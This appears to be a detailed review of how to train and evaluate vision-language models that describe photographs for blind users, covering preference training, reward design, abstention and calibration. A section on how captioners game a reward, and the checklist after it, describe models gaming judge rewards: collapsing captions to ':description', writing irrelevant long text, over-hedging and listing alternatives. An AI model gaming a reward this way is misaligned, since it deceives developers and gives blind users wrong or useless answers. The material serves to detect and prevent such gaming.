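P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, given the image and question, and P₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it. A smaller β lets the trained model differ more from the original.

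Suppose the dose printed on a box is 6 mg, and the original model gives "6 mg" a probability of 0.30 and "8 mg" 0.60. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training raises "6 mg" to 0.45 and lowers "8 mg" to 0.30, the bracketed term equals ln 1.5 − ln 0.5, or 1.10. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.640. The formula doesn't include the printed dose, so if the rater had chosen "8 mg", the same procedure would have trained the model towards the wrong dose.

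### Where the verdicts can come from

Sighted annotators are the most direct source of correct pairs, but checking long descriptions is slow. Ye and colleagues compared human corrections with automatic checking. A reward model trained on 10,000 automatically checked pairs matched the preferences in six other datasets 71.3% of the time on average, compared with 61.4% for one trained on human corrections. However, automated methods had produced five of those six datasets, so the result may partly reflect similarities between automated methods.

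Judge models can check every answer during training, but they may share the errors of the model they are correcting. This risk was unusually high in *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3-VL 2B to judge the correctness of captions while training another copy of the same model to write them. The judge also checked at most five claims per caption.

Verified answers, such as the dose on a prescription label that the developer printed, avoid this problem. They are scarce, so researchers often use questions with model-written answers instead. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a caption according to how many multiple-choice questions a text-only model could answer from it. A large Qwen model wrote the questions and answers. A smaller one then tried each question with and without the image, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right with the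 image and wrong without it.

That filter removes questions a model can guess, but it also removes those the smaller model couldn't answer from the picture. The researchers trained a captioner that started from this same small model, so the reward could teach it to mention details it already recognised but gave it little practice in reading text it had previously misread, even though blind users need both.

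### Answers produced without the image as bad examples

Another approach is to have the model answer without the image and use that answer as the rejected one in DPO. This needs no judge, and it directly targets the model's tendency to give answers that its language prior makes likely. Shin tried it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 3,000 open-ended questions, using the reference answers as the preferred ones. Shin discarded the 21.5% of usable answers produced without the image that matched the reference, which left 2,347 pairs.

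One version of the training also gave extra weight to the words in a rejected answer that depended least on the image:

weight = 1 + λ × BTS

BTS is Shin's "blind trust" score for each word, and the weighting applied only to content words. With λ at 1, the average weight was 1.03, so this version was nearly identical to ordinary DPO.

Neither version helped. On the three sets of yes-or-no questions about objects, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, and the weighting made no measurable difference. The trained models more often answered "no" when the object was present. With the weighted version, the share of long captions with an invented object fell from 51.4% to 49.6%, a change that chance could explain. Shin ran each version only once, on a small dataset, so a different set-up might do better.

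Some of the pairs point to one possible reason. When the question was what a truck sold, the preferred answer was "ice cream" and the rejected one was "Food", which is vague but true. When the question was which website held a picture's copyright, the rejected answer was "Unknown". Rejecting that answer is fair if the name is legible, but a model trained on many pairs that reject "Unknown" and none that prefer it may learn to guess when the print is unreadable. A developer using this method should add photographs where "I can't read it" is the preferred answer.

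The training also spoiled a useful diagnostic of how much the model uses visual evidence. Before training, the image typically made the model's chosen word about 1.8 times as likely as it was without the image. Afterwards the figure was about 220,000, even though accuracy had fallen. The model had learned to respond very differently when the image was missing, which didn't help it interpret the image when it was there.

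### PAVE: better references and a reward that puts truth first

PAVE, a training method that Li and colleagues published in November 2026, first improves the answers that a model learns to imitate. GPT-4o mini scored the reference answers to questions about the EgoBlind videos from 0 to 100, using six criteria based on Kim and colleagues' research with blind people: accurate directions, accurate distances, safe and usable advice, no hallucination, enough information, and brevity.

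References that scored at least 85 stayed as they were. Gemini 3.6 Flash used the video to revise the others up to twice, without access to GPT-4o mini's scores or reasons. If a question still had no acceptable answer, the system generated a new answer from the video and dropped the question if that answer also failed. Four people then checked the results against the videos.

Some of the original reference answers were useless or dangerous. When one person asked how to open a suitcase, the original answer was "Just open it", while the new one explains where to find the zip. Another person asked whether it was clear to cross the street. The original answer was "Yes", but the new one is no, because a three-wheeled vehicle is moving on the person's right. Training on the original answer would teach a model to tell people the street is clear when it isn't.

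The model first learns to imitate the new references. Its instructions depend on the first word of the question. They cover positions and steps for "how" and "where", visible evidence for "what", and giving a clear decision for other openings.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes eight answers to each question. GPT-4o mini compares them with the references and gives each one a correctness score *C* of 0 or 1 and a quality score *S* from 0 to 5, based on the six criteria. The reward is:

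*R* = 2*C* + *S*/5

Here is how it would work for the chicken, with invented answers and scores:

| Answer | *C* | *S* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably 4 November. The first digit is faint." | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| The right date, with a longer warning | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
| "14 November 2026." | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| A rambling answer with the wrong date | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

A right answer always scores at least 2 and a wrong one at most 1, so good wording can never make a wrong answer outscore a right one. This is clearly better than averaging correctness with usefulness ratings, which could rank a confident but wrong date first.

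The formula can still make a wrong answer more likely, because training favors any answer whose reward is above the average for its group. The average in the table is 1.75, so both wrong answers become less likely. But suppose that only one of eight answers is right, with a reward of 3.0, while one polished wrong answer gets 1.0 and six poor ones get 0.2 each. The average is then 0.65, so training makes the polished wrong answer more likely too. An accurate evaluator should seldom give a wrong answer full marks for quality, since hallucination is one of the criteria. Giving every wrong answer the same reward is safer, because it keeps them all below the average whenever the group contains a right one.

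PAVE discards any group in which all eight answers are wrong, because training on it would teach the model to word its mistakes better. If all eight are right, PAVE uses the group only when the quality scores differ by at least two points.

The reward also favours guessing. If the reference contains the date, saying the date is unreadable counts as wrong, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than an equally well-written abstention.

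### How much PAVE improved the models

PAVE did best with InternVL2.5-8B as its starting model, or backbone. It answered 67.00% of 1,091 test questions correctly, against 62.88% for a matched baseline that learned from the same new references but used EgoBlind's original training method. The untrained backbone scored 54.35%. The gains from each stage, in percentage points, were:

| Stage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
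|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the references | 2.66 | 6.42 | 7.24 |
| Adding the instructions | 0.46 | 3.57 | 3.21 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The last row amounts to 4, 8 and 10 more correct answers out of 1,091. Chance could easily explain differences that small, although all three were in the same direction. A team with a limited budget should correct its reference answers before it designs an elaborate reward.

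Even the gain from the references may be overstated, because the test references came from the same process as the training ones. A model trained on the new references would also have learned their usual wording and level of detail, which may explain some of its higher score. The human check should have removed many false references, but it doesn't address this advantage.

GPT-4o mini also approved the references, gave the rewards and scored the final test. If it tends to accept a certain kind of error, that error could pass all three stages. The paper's "BLV Score", which rose from 3.07 to 3.29 out of 5 on InternVL, is GPT-4o mini's rating, so it doesn't show that blind people would prefer the new answers. A fairer test would use references written independently by sighted people, a different judge, and ratings from blind people.

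The evaluator can overrate answers that offer several options. On questions about using tools and appliances, the untrained InternVL scored 75.41% and the PAVE version 62.30%. Li and colleagues explain that untrained models sometimes name several possible actions, such as pressing a button or pulling a handle, and get credit if one is right. A user standing at a door can safely try both actions, but a user who hears that a tablet is "6 or 8 mg" still doesn't know the dose.

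If that explanation is correct, the untrained model's score is too high. But the training rewards came from the same evaluator, so a model could have learned to list alternatives. PAVE's answers on InternVL averaged 6.4 tokens, against 10.4 for the baseline, which suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. Counting the answers that offer alternatives before and after training would show whether it did.

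### Separate rewards for precision and richness

PAVE's rewards suit short answers, which a judge can mark as right or wrong. A long description usually contains both true and false claims. Ye and colleagues handled this with two reward models, one for precision and one for what they call richness. They split each description into claims and had several open models vote on whether each claim was true. They then trained the precision model to prefer the description in each pair with the larger share of true claims, and the richness model to prefer the one with more claims, true or not. Reinforcement learning used the sum of the two models' scores.

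Rewarding only precision teaches a model to say less, because even the description that gave only the ointment's name had perfect precision. The easiest way to raise the reward is to keep the obvious claims and drop any that might be false, including the dose. If only richness is rewarded, the model learns to invent details, because an invented detail raises the reward as much as a real one.

Ye and colleagues compared the rewards on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. They used DCScore, their claim-level metric:

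| Reward | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.50 | 25.55 |
| Precision only | 25.21 | 26.23 |
| Richness only | 10.03 | 15.11 |
| Both | 34.52 | 37.73 |

The combination was far better than either reward alone. Since DCScore merges precision and coverage, the table can't show whether the precision-only models became less informative. Tang and colleagues measured precision and coverage separately on images from a text-reading test. When they rewarded only correctness, the correctness score rose from 82.32 to 83.55, but the share of questions a model could answer from the caption fell from 50.16% to 40.45%. Rewarding both raised the two scores above their starting values, to 83.09 and 55.34%. Leaving out text that appears in an image is especially harmful to blind readers.

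Ye and colleagues trained a 7B model on both rewards and achieved one of the largest published reductions in invented objects. The share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 47.8% to 5.1%, though this measure covers only common objects. Its accuracy on VizWiz questions, which is more relevant to blind users, improved much less, from 50.0% to 55.2%.

For an app, the developer should reward coverage of the facts the user needs instead of the number of claims, so that describing the towel under the ointment adds nothing to the reward.

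### How captioners game a reward

*Reward gaming*, also called reward hacking, happens when training raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Xing and colleagues saw two clear cases when they used judge models to reward whole captions. One judge scored short captions higher, and the captions shrank until the model produced only ":description". The other scored long captions higher, and the model learned to write long passages unrelated to the image.

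Their own reward, based on answering questions, worked much better. On a group of tests of how many questions a caption can answer, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model from 39.9% to 48.3%, level with a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video. But the reward does not penalize a false claim if none of the questions depend on it. Tang and colleagues found that captions from Xing and colleagues' model were slightly less correct than those from the model it started from (66.91 against 67.77). They also plotted a training run in which correctness dropped markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising.

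If a reward based on object lists only penalises invented objects, it encourages captions that mention fewer objects of any kind, as Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. They used a reward that combined the precision and coverage of objects in one score, and cut object hallucination by up to 41% on everyday photographs and 29% on a more complex set.

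In the paper's example, the original caption for a picture of a skier included a snowboarder, spectators, trees and a chairlift that weren't there. The new caption leaves them all out, but it ends by describing a "serene and focused atmosphere". A reward that counts objects can't discourage this kind of editorializing.

*ClaimDiff-RL* compared a single score for the whole caption with rewards based on separate claims, using Gemini 3 Pro as the judge for both. For the single score, the judge had instructions to reward good coverage but not length. Training with this score still made captions much shorter, with fewer false claims but more missing facts. When the single-score judge had no reference caption, the model's score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1. A claim-based reward that compared the caption's errors with those in the reference raised it to 49.8. That reward also gave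 a neutral score when the judge found no differences to check, so a vague caption couldn't get full marks by avoiding specific claims.

The developer still has to choose a balance between false claims and omissions. With equal weights for all errors, the captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. With the heaviest weight on false claims, they averaged 1.32 false claims and 0.92 missing facts. Neither weighting is better for every photograph. On a medicine label, both the dose and the warnings matter, so the harm weights that blind people set for the test should also guide the reward.

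The method also treats hedging as a way to game the reward, since a model can avoid errors by adding "possibly" to everything. The judge allowed hedges when the image was unclear, but a second penalty counted hedging phrases and reduced the reward once a caption exceeded its allowance, even if the image was unclear. Without this penalty, hedges rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per hundred words, while the number of false claims barely changed. The penalty may be reasonable for sharp web images, but on a blind person's blurred photograph of a label, it could punish the caution that the reader needs. An app's developer should therefore penalise hedges only where a sighted person can read the detail.

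These results can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different models and tests. Most of the pictures were also clearer than the ones blind people take. The results do support rewarding precision and coverage together, and checking individual claims rather than scoring whole captions.

### A training recipe

The evidence favours correcting the examples first, then using ratings from blind people only after someone has checked the facts.

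1. **Collect photographs with known answers.** Start with requests from blind users who have agreed to share them, along with the facts they needed. Add photographs of labels printed for imaginary patients. Keep the test photographs out of training.
2. **Correct the reference answers.** Sighted people check every fact, and blind people revise the wording and level of detail. Train the model to imitate these answers before trying reinforcement learning.
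3. **Generate several answers to each request.** Sighted people check every claim about a dose, allergen or date. A judge model from another company can check the rest, if people audit its decisions.
4. **Let blind people choose between true answers.** Whichever one they prefer, the model learns from a correct example.
5. **Put truth first in the reward.** Give every answer with a dangerous false claim the same lowest reward. Rank the others by false claims and needed facts, and use blind people's preferences to separate answers that are equally good on both.

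The fourth step solves much of the original problem. If evaluators compare "Probably 4 November. The first digit is faint" with a longer warning, they will probably choose the shorter one, and the model will learn to give brief warnings.

DPO works better when the two answers in a pair differ only in the fact that matters, such as "6 mg" and "8 mg" in a description of a label. If the true answer is also longer, the model may learn to write longer answers without learning to read the label.

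Training on descriptions can also make the model worse at answering questions. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, training a model to imitate long captions lowered its average score on five question-answering tests from 66.90 to 58.23, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of the loss. Blind users rely on follow-up questions, so the training set should include many short questions and answers.

### Checks for a reward that the model is gaming

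The developer should save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and test each copy on the same photographs. The developer should not use the reward to choose which copy to release.

| Check | Sign of gaming |
|---|---|
| Sighted people check a random sample of claims | The reward rises while accuracy stays level or falls |
| A second judge, not used in training, scores the answers | Only the training judge's scores improve |
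| Count needed facts as well as false claims | Both fall together |
| Count hedges separately on clear and unreadable photographs | Hedges increase on clear ones or vanish from unreadable ones |
| Count answers that offer alternatives | The model lists options more often |
| Score each answer against a similar but wrong photograph | The reward hardly drops |

If the reward hardly drops when a description is paired with the wrong photograph, the judge is probably scoring the text and making little use of the image. The developer should repair the judge before training further.

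People should also read the answers with the highest rewards, because a new trick is likely to appear there first. They would have noticed ":description" immediately. A subtler trick, such as leaving out the strength whenever the print is small, may show up only when they compare the answers with the list of needed facts.

Blind evaluators can also rate how plausible they find the false claims that remain after training. If those claims have become more plausible, users will catch fewer of them, so a fall in complaints will not prove that the training worked.

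## Getting a model to say when it cannot tell

Some photographs do not contain the answer to the user's question. If a man's thumb covers the expiry month on his box of tablets, the model can only guess or abstain. More than a quarter of the questions in VizWiz were unanswerable from the photograph. But needless abstentions leave people without help. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app declined 59 questions that were answerable from the photographs, and the participant's phrasing seemed to affect whether it declined.

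### When a guess is worth the risk

One way to set the threshold is to give a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. Here *k* is the number of right answers it would take to make up for one wrong one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected value of giving it is:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is more than 0, the value of abstaining, only if:

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

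A wrong shirt colour might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. For a medicine dose, *k* might be 9, which makes the threshold 90%. A model with an 80% chance of being right should therefore give the colour (expected value 0.6) but not the dose (−1.0). The blind evaluators who set the harm weights for the test can also choose *k*. For a drug that is dangerous at twice the dose, they might choose 99, which makes the threshold 99%.

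An abstention is worth more than 0 if it helps the person take a better photograph. If it is worth *b*, the threshold becomes (*k* + *b*) / (1 + *k*). When *b* is 0.5, the threshold rises to 75% for the shirt and 95% for the dose, so an app that gives good advice on retaking photographs should guess less often. When there is no time for another photograph, such as when reading the number on a departing bus, *b* can be negative, which lowers the threshold.

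A cautious answer such as "probably 6 mg" falls between answering and abstaining. If the warning led half of listeners to check the dose before taking it, the average harm from an error would fall from 9 to 4.5, and the threshold would fall to 82%. A developer would have to test with blind users whether warnings have that effect.

The same points can serve as a training reward. Unlike PAVE's reward, which favours guessing, this one would favour it only above the threshold.

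### False answers and needless abstentions in VizWiz-LF

In 2024, Huh and colleagues tested abstention on VizWiz-LF, their collection of long answers to 600 VizWiz questions. Crowd workers had labelled 230 of the questions unanswerable. Six models answered all 600, first without instructions to abstain and then with a prompt that told them to do so if the photograph was too blurred or dark, or did not show the object or text. All six models are now out of date, but the results show how reducing one kind of error can increase the other.

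Without the instruction, GPT-4V abstained on 82% of the unanswerable questions, but it also abstained on 47% of all questions, and its precision was 0.66, meaning that about a third of its abstentions were needless. Gemini caught only 14% of the unanswerable questions, rising to 51% with the instruction. These rates correspond to roughly the following counts:

| | False answers (of 230 unanswerable) | Needless abstentions (of 370 answerable) |
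|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 41 | 96 |
| GPT-4V, instructed | 28 | 134 |
| Gemini | 198 | 9 |
| Gemini, instructed | 113 | 63 |
| LLaVA, instructed | 60 | 73 |

Another breakdown in the paper implies that GPT-4V gave about 94 false answers and 141 needless abstentions without the instruction, so its counts are less certain than the others.

The instruction prevented 13 false answers from GPT-4V but also stopped it from answering 38 answerable questions. If those 38 answers would have been right, the instruction was worthwhile only if *k* was above about 3, as it would be for medicines but not for shirts. For Gemini, the instruction prevented 85 false answers and stopped 54 answers to answerable questions, so it was worthwhile for both medicines and shirts.

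Huh and colleagues also tried having each model review its own answer, and having GPT-4 pick the most consistent of five answers. Neither worked better than the instruction, but disagreement between repeated answers can still be a useful warning. When someone asked which side turned off an oven, Gemini answered "left" twice and "right" twice, and once replied that the image was too blurry to tell. An app should not present any of those answers as fact. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same false detail.

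### Disputed labels

These counts are only as reliable as the labels. The paper's text reports 52% agreement between the expert describers and the crowd on answerability, but its own counts give 73%, which matches the experts' accuracy in the paper's table. The experts answered 99 questions that the crowd had labelled unanswerable and did not answer 61 that the crowd had labelled answerable, for a total of 160 disagreements in 600 questions.

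Many of the disputed questions had a partial answer. One person asked for all the spices in a cabinet, and several crowd workers called this unanswerable. The expert listed five, including oregano and black pepper, and warned that other jars had no visible label. That is probably the most helpful reply, but it would count as a failure to abstain under the scoring. In another case, most of the crowd workers who named a brand of shoes said Vans, but others said Keds. The expert replied that the picture was blurred and did not show the brand label. This counted as a needless abstention, although the crowd's disagreement suggests that the expert was right.

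Time may explain some of the differences, because the crowd workers took about 36 seconds per question and the experts nearly four minutes. A developer should give checkers enough time and have them record which parts of the answer are visible. Reporting results with and without the disputed questions would also help.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as abstaining. Huh and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if even one sentence said that the model could not answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of physics questions about videos, counts a hedged guess as an answer. "It might be pasta sauce, but I can't read the label" would be an abstention in the first study and an answer in the second. Counting hedged guesses separately would avoid this inconsistency.

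### Abstention in current models

More recent models still seldom abstain unless prompted to consider whether they can answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tests models on 300 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable. The test excludes questions whose wording gives away whether they can be answered. Each model answered the questions in one run and, in another, judged whether a viewer could reliably answer them from the image.

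| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Judged unanswerable questions unanswerable | Judged answerable questions answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

An app could therefore ask the model for this judgment first and withhold the answer if the judgment is "no". Whether it should depends on the model and on *k*. If 200 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the check would prevent about 155 false answers from GPT-5.4-mini and block about 79 answers to answerable questions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it would prevent about 168 false answers and block about 466 answers to answerable questions. Blocking that many answers makes sense for questions about medicine doses, but it would make the app nearly useless for questions about shirts.

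These are the companies' smaller models, and larger ones may do better. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept the harder ones, so the percentages do not predict results on blind people's photographs. The three models abstained more often on unanswerable questions about text (29% to 48%), but the test had only about 21 of these.

He and Chen also examined the internal states of two small Qwen models and could usually tell from them whether a question was answerable, even when the model answered one that wasn't. They suggest that training rewards answering so heavily that this information has little effect on the reply. Their remedy, Rep2Act, trains a model to first write whether it will answer or abstain. It raised the share of correct decisions on their own test from 57% to 86% for the smaller model, but on two other sets of questions the share rose only from 53%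 to 57% and from 51% to 55%. Such training may therefore not carry over to blind people's photographs, and a developer would need to test it on them.

Offering answer options can also make a model less likely to abstain. In *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) asked unanswerable questions about surreal pictures and fictional characters, such as how Zeus generates electricity. For existing characters, GPT-4.1 abstained 79% of the time without answer options but only 14% when given four. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 61% to 15%. The pictures were nothing like a medicine label, but a question such as "Is this the 6 mg or the 8 mg box?" also offers options. A developer should test whether the model still abstains on such questions when the digit is illegible.

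Models also have trouble with hidden objects. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions about objects that were partly or wholly out of sight, and none scored above 55% on both the precision and the recall of its abstentions.

### Making confidence match accuracy

The threshold is useful only if the app has a good estimate of *p*. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about medicine labels and states its confidence each time:

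| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |

The *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each row, is 12.5 points. An app with a 90% threshold would give only the first 50 answers. With *k* at 9, the 35 right answers would earn 35 points and the 15 wrong ones would lose 135, for a total of −100, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

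Besides having a low calibration error, a model has to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model got 65 of 100 answers right and stated 65% confidence for every answer, it would have no calibration error, but its confidence would not help the app decide which answers to withhold.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on 100 photographs of food. The model had to pick the dish from four options as the photographs were made darker, blurrier or otherwise worse. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. On the darkest photographs, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about the same as random guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%.

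The probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answers were usually more informative. In most conditions, when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher probability more than 90% of the time. But the model made only one mistake on the clean photographs and seven on the most blurred ones, so these figures are based on very few errors. On the darkest photographs, the probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. Neither kind of confidence reliably shows that a photograph is too dark, so an app should check the brightness before sending the photograph to the model.

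Training can make stated confidence more accurate. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, built on an earlier reward that gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. The average penalty is always lowest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right.

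One method trains the model to state separate confidences for what the image shows and for its reasoning. This could help a blind person decide whether to take another photograph, which can fix an unclear label but not a mistake in arithmetic. Across 13 tests, the method reduced the average calibration error of Qwen3-VL-4B from 42.1 to 9.8 points, compared with 16.7 for the best alternative method. Most of the tests covered mathematics and logic, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on blurred packaging.

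The visual confidence is also trained on an estimate instead of verified answers. The estimate is high when hiding most of the image changes the model's predictions a lot and when the model strongly favours particular words. Both could happen when the model misreads a smudged 6 as an 8. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that this training reduced calibration error without tying the stated confidence more closely to the model's own reasoning. The connection was weakest for the visual part in all the methods it tested.

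So a developer should set the threshold from results on blind users' photographs instead of trusting the model's stated confidence. If medicine answers with a stated confidence of about 97% are right 90% of the time, the app should require more than 97%. This takes a lot of data, because 29 correct answers in a row are barely enough to show with 95% confidence that accuracy is above 90%. The developer should also test dark, blurred and badly framed photographs separately, and repeat all of these checks whenever the model changes.

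### What a useful abstention contains

Some responses that counted as abstentions in VizWiz-LF would not have helped users. When one user asked for an expiry date, GPT-4V replied, "Sorry, I can't provide help with that request." The user could not tell whether the date was illegible or a rule had blocked the answer. Another user asked whether there was a phone number in the picture, and Gemini replied that "the context" did not mention one.

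A useful abstention covers what is visible, what is missing, why, and how to get it. For the box of tablets, it could read, "The expiry year is 2028, but your thumb covers the month. Slide your thumb off the bottom edge of the box and take another photo." The year alone may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the tablets expired long ago.

When a model abstains, its reason has to be right, because it determines what the user does next. In one of He and Chen's examples, the question was about the number on a distant billboard. Two methods abstained but wrongly said there was no billboard. If an app told a blind woman that a carton had no use-by date when the date was just too small to read, she might stop looking for it. With the smaller Qwen model, one of these methods chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, but only 26% of its responses also gave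 the right answer or the right reason for abstaining. Tests of abstention should therefore score the reason as well as the decision.

He and Chen sort the reasons into six groups, each of which calls for different advice:

| Why the answer is missing | Example of a useful reply |
|---|---|
| Too small | "I can see a label, but the print is too small. Move the phone closer to the tin." |
| Covered | "Your fingers cover the flavour. Hold the tin by its top and bottom." |
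| Outside the picture | "The cooking time runs off the right edge. Move the phone to the right." |
| Unreadable text | "The dose is blurred. Rest your elbows on the table and try again." |
| Not there | "This side has only a barcode. Turn the box over." |
| Not something a photo can show | "I can't tell whether the milk smells sour. The use-by date is 9 December." |

### Helping people retake the photograph

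Many users do not get advice like this. Garg and colleagues surveyed blind and low-vision people, who complained that apps told them a photograph was poor without explaining how to improve it. One found it hard to work out "if it's a lighting, placement, or angle issue". Of the 47 people who commented on Be My AI's feedback, 26 were positive and 21 had mixed or negative experiences, often because they still had to rely on trial and error. Several wanted guidance while pointing the camera instead of afterwards.

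The respondents also rated, from 1 to 4, how much each problem affected descriptions and how well their tools helped them detect it:

| Problem | Effect on descriptions | Help from tools |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 3.54 | 2.75 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| Distance | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Hand position | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Lighting | 3.15 | 2.35 |
| Rotation | 3.13 | 2.58 |

Distance and hand position have the widest gaps, so developers should probably work on those first. The ratings are people's impressions, and a user may not know that a finger caused an error, which is also why an app needs to tell them.

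Live guidance can help users before they take a photograph. Seeing AI, for example, beeps as a barcode comes into view. Fourteen respondents liked this, but 27 had mixed or negative experiences. One called it "a game of hot and cold". Others found it hard to hold the phone steady or make small adjustments, and some said the app tried to get the whole object into view when they needed only a small part.

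Spoken directions can be more specific than beeps. Google's *4 new AI-powered Pixel and Android accessibility updates* describes Guided Frame, a Pixel camera feature that tells people to tilt their face up or down or to pan left or right, then takes the picture automatically. Guided Vision, the Gemini Live feature that Keverenge described, extends this help to questions about objects and text. According to InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026), its spoken directions should help when what the user asked about is out of view. Someone who has found a product can then ask for its expiry date. Because the directions can depend on the question, this could solve the problem of apps that require the whole object to be in view. Google warns people not to use the feature for navigation, moving around safely or detecting obstacles.

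Directions also need to specify whether to move the phone or the object. If a label runs off the right edge of the picture, the user can move the phone to the right or the tin to the left, so "move right" could make things worse if the user moves the tin. References to things the user can feel, such as the rim of the tin or the flap of the box, are easier to follow than positions in a picture. People who cannot hold a phone steady may need advice to put it on a stand or lean it against something.

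A developer can test the guidance by giving blind people products with known labels and recording how many attempts and how much time they need to get a readable photograph. The developer should also check each direction against the video, since a wrong one wastes an attempt and may lead users to blame themselves. If two or three attempts fail, the app should stop asking for photographs and offer a call to a person, because the print may have worn off.

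## Giving blind readers ways to check a description

Declining to answer or suggesting a new photograph helps only when the app detects a problem. If it misreads a 6 as an 8 in a sharp photograph and gives no warning, the reader needs another way to discover the error. Blind people have worked out several ways, and researchers have begun to build tools that make checking faster.

### How blind people check descriptions now

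For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the United States about how they check descriptions. Only seven participants used Be My AI at the time, in autumn 2023, but most of the participants' methods would work with any app.

Participants noticed many errors because the descriptions conflicted with what they already knew. One participant tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. But prior knowledge can also make people doubt a correct description. When told there was a vending machine in the staff room, another participant doubted it because they had never come across one in a school, but a colleague confirmed that it was there.

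Blind readers can check some descriptions within seconds by touch or sound. An app described one participant's item as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the participant could feel corn on the cob through the cellophane. Another participant could often tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. Smell can help identify coffee or soap. Readers can't use these senses to read ordinary print or to check a photograph that a friend has sent. Even with the products in their hands, Hong and Kacorri's participants caught only about half of an app's errors.

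Some people check a description by taking more photographs. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees takes three or four from different angles and believes the answer if it is "bottle" three times. This can expose an error caused by glare, but a model that tends to answer "tomatoes" may give the same wrong answer each time.

Others check with a second app. One of the 26 participants photographed a room, and one app described a clock while another described a hat. The conflict was a useful warning, but the participant still didn't know whether either object was there. A participant who had used Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone had a more decisive test. They called the number and reached the school counsellor.

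Participants also checked with sighted people, and planned to do so when a mistake would matter. For small things they asked whoever was nearby. For example, one participant asked the driver who picked them up to confirm the colour of a shirt. One participant's father showed them where to point the camera on a utility bill to capture the amount but not the account number.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Time and privacy |
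|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Details that don't fit a familiar place or object | Any error that sounds likely | Almost no time, nothing shared |
| Touch, sound or smell | The wrong container, material or contents | Print, colour, and everything in a sent photograph | Seconds, nothing shared |
| More photographs | Errors caused by glare, angle or a covered label | Errors the model repeats | A minute or more, further images uploaded |
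| A second app | Errors that only one app makes | Errors that both make | A second description to hear, and often a second company receives the photograph |
| A sighted person | Most visible errors | Details that the person overlooks or can't read | Possibly a wait, and the person sees the letter or the room |

### Comparing nine descriptions

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated the comparison between apps in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Their system has GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro describe the same picture three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then splits the nine descriptions into claims and groups those about the same thing. It writes one merged description, in which a table might be "marble or glass or wood", and a short summary of which claims matched across models, which conflicted and which came from only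 one model.

Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested it on nine pictures that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Three involved tasks that models do badly, such as reading maps and graphs; three were poor photographs; and three called for an opinion. Each participant heard a single description for three of the pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the other three. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything false, speculative or opinionated.

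| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Factual flags that were right | 18 of 23 (78%) | 69 of 86 (80%) | 91 of 104 (88%) |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

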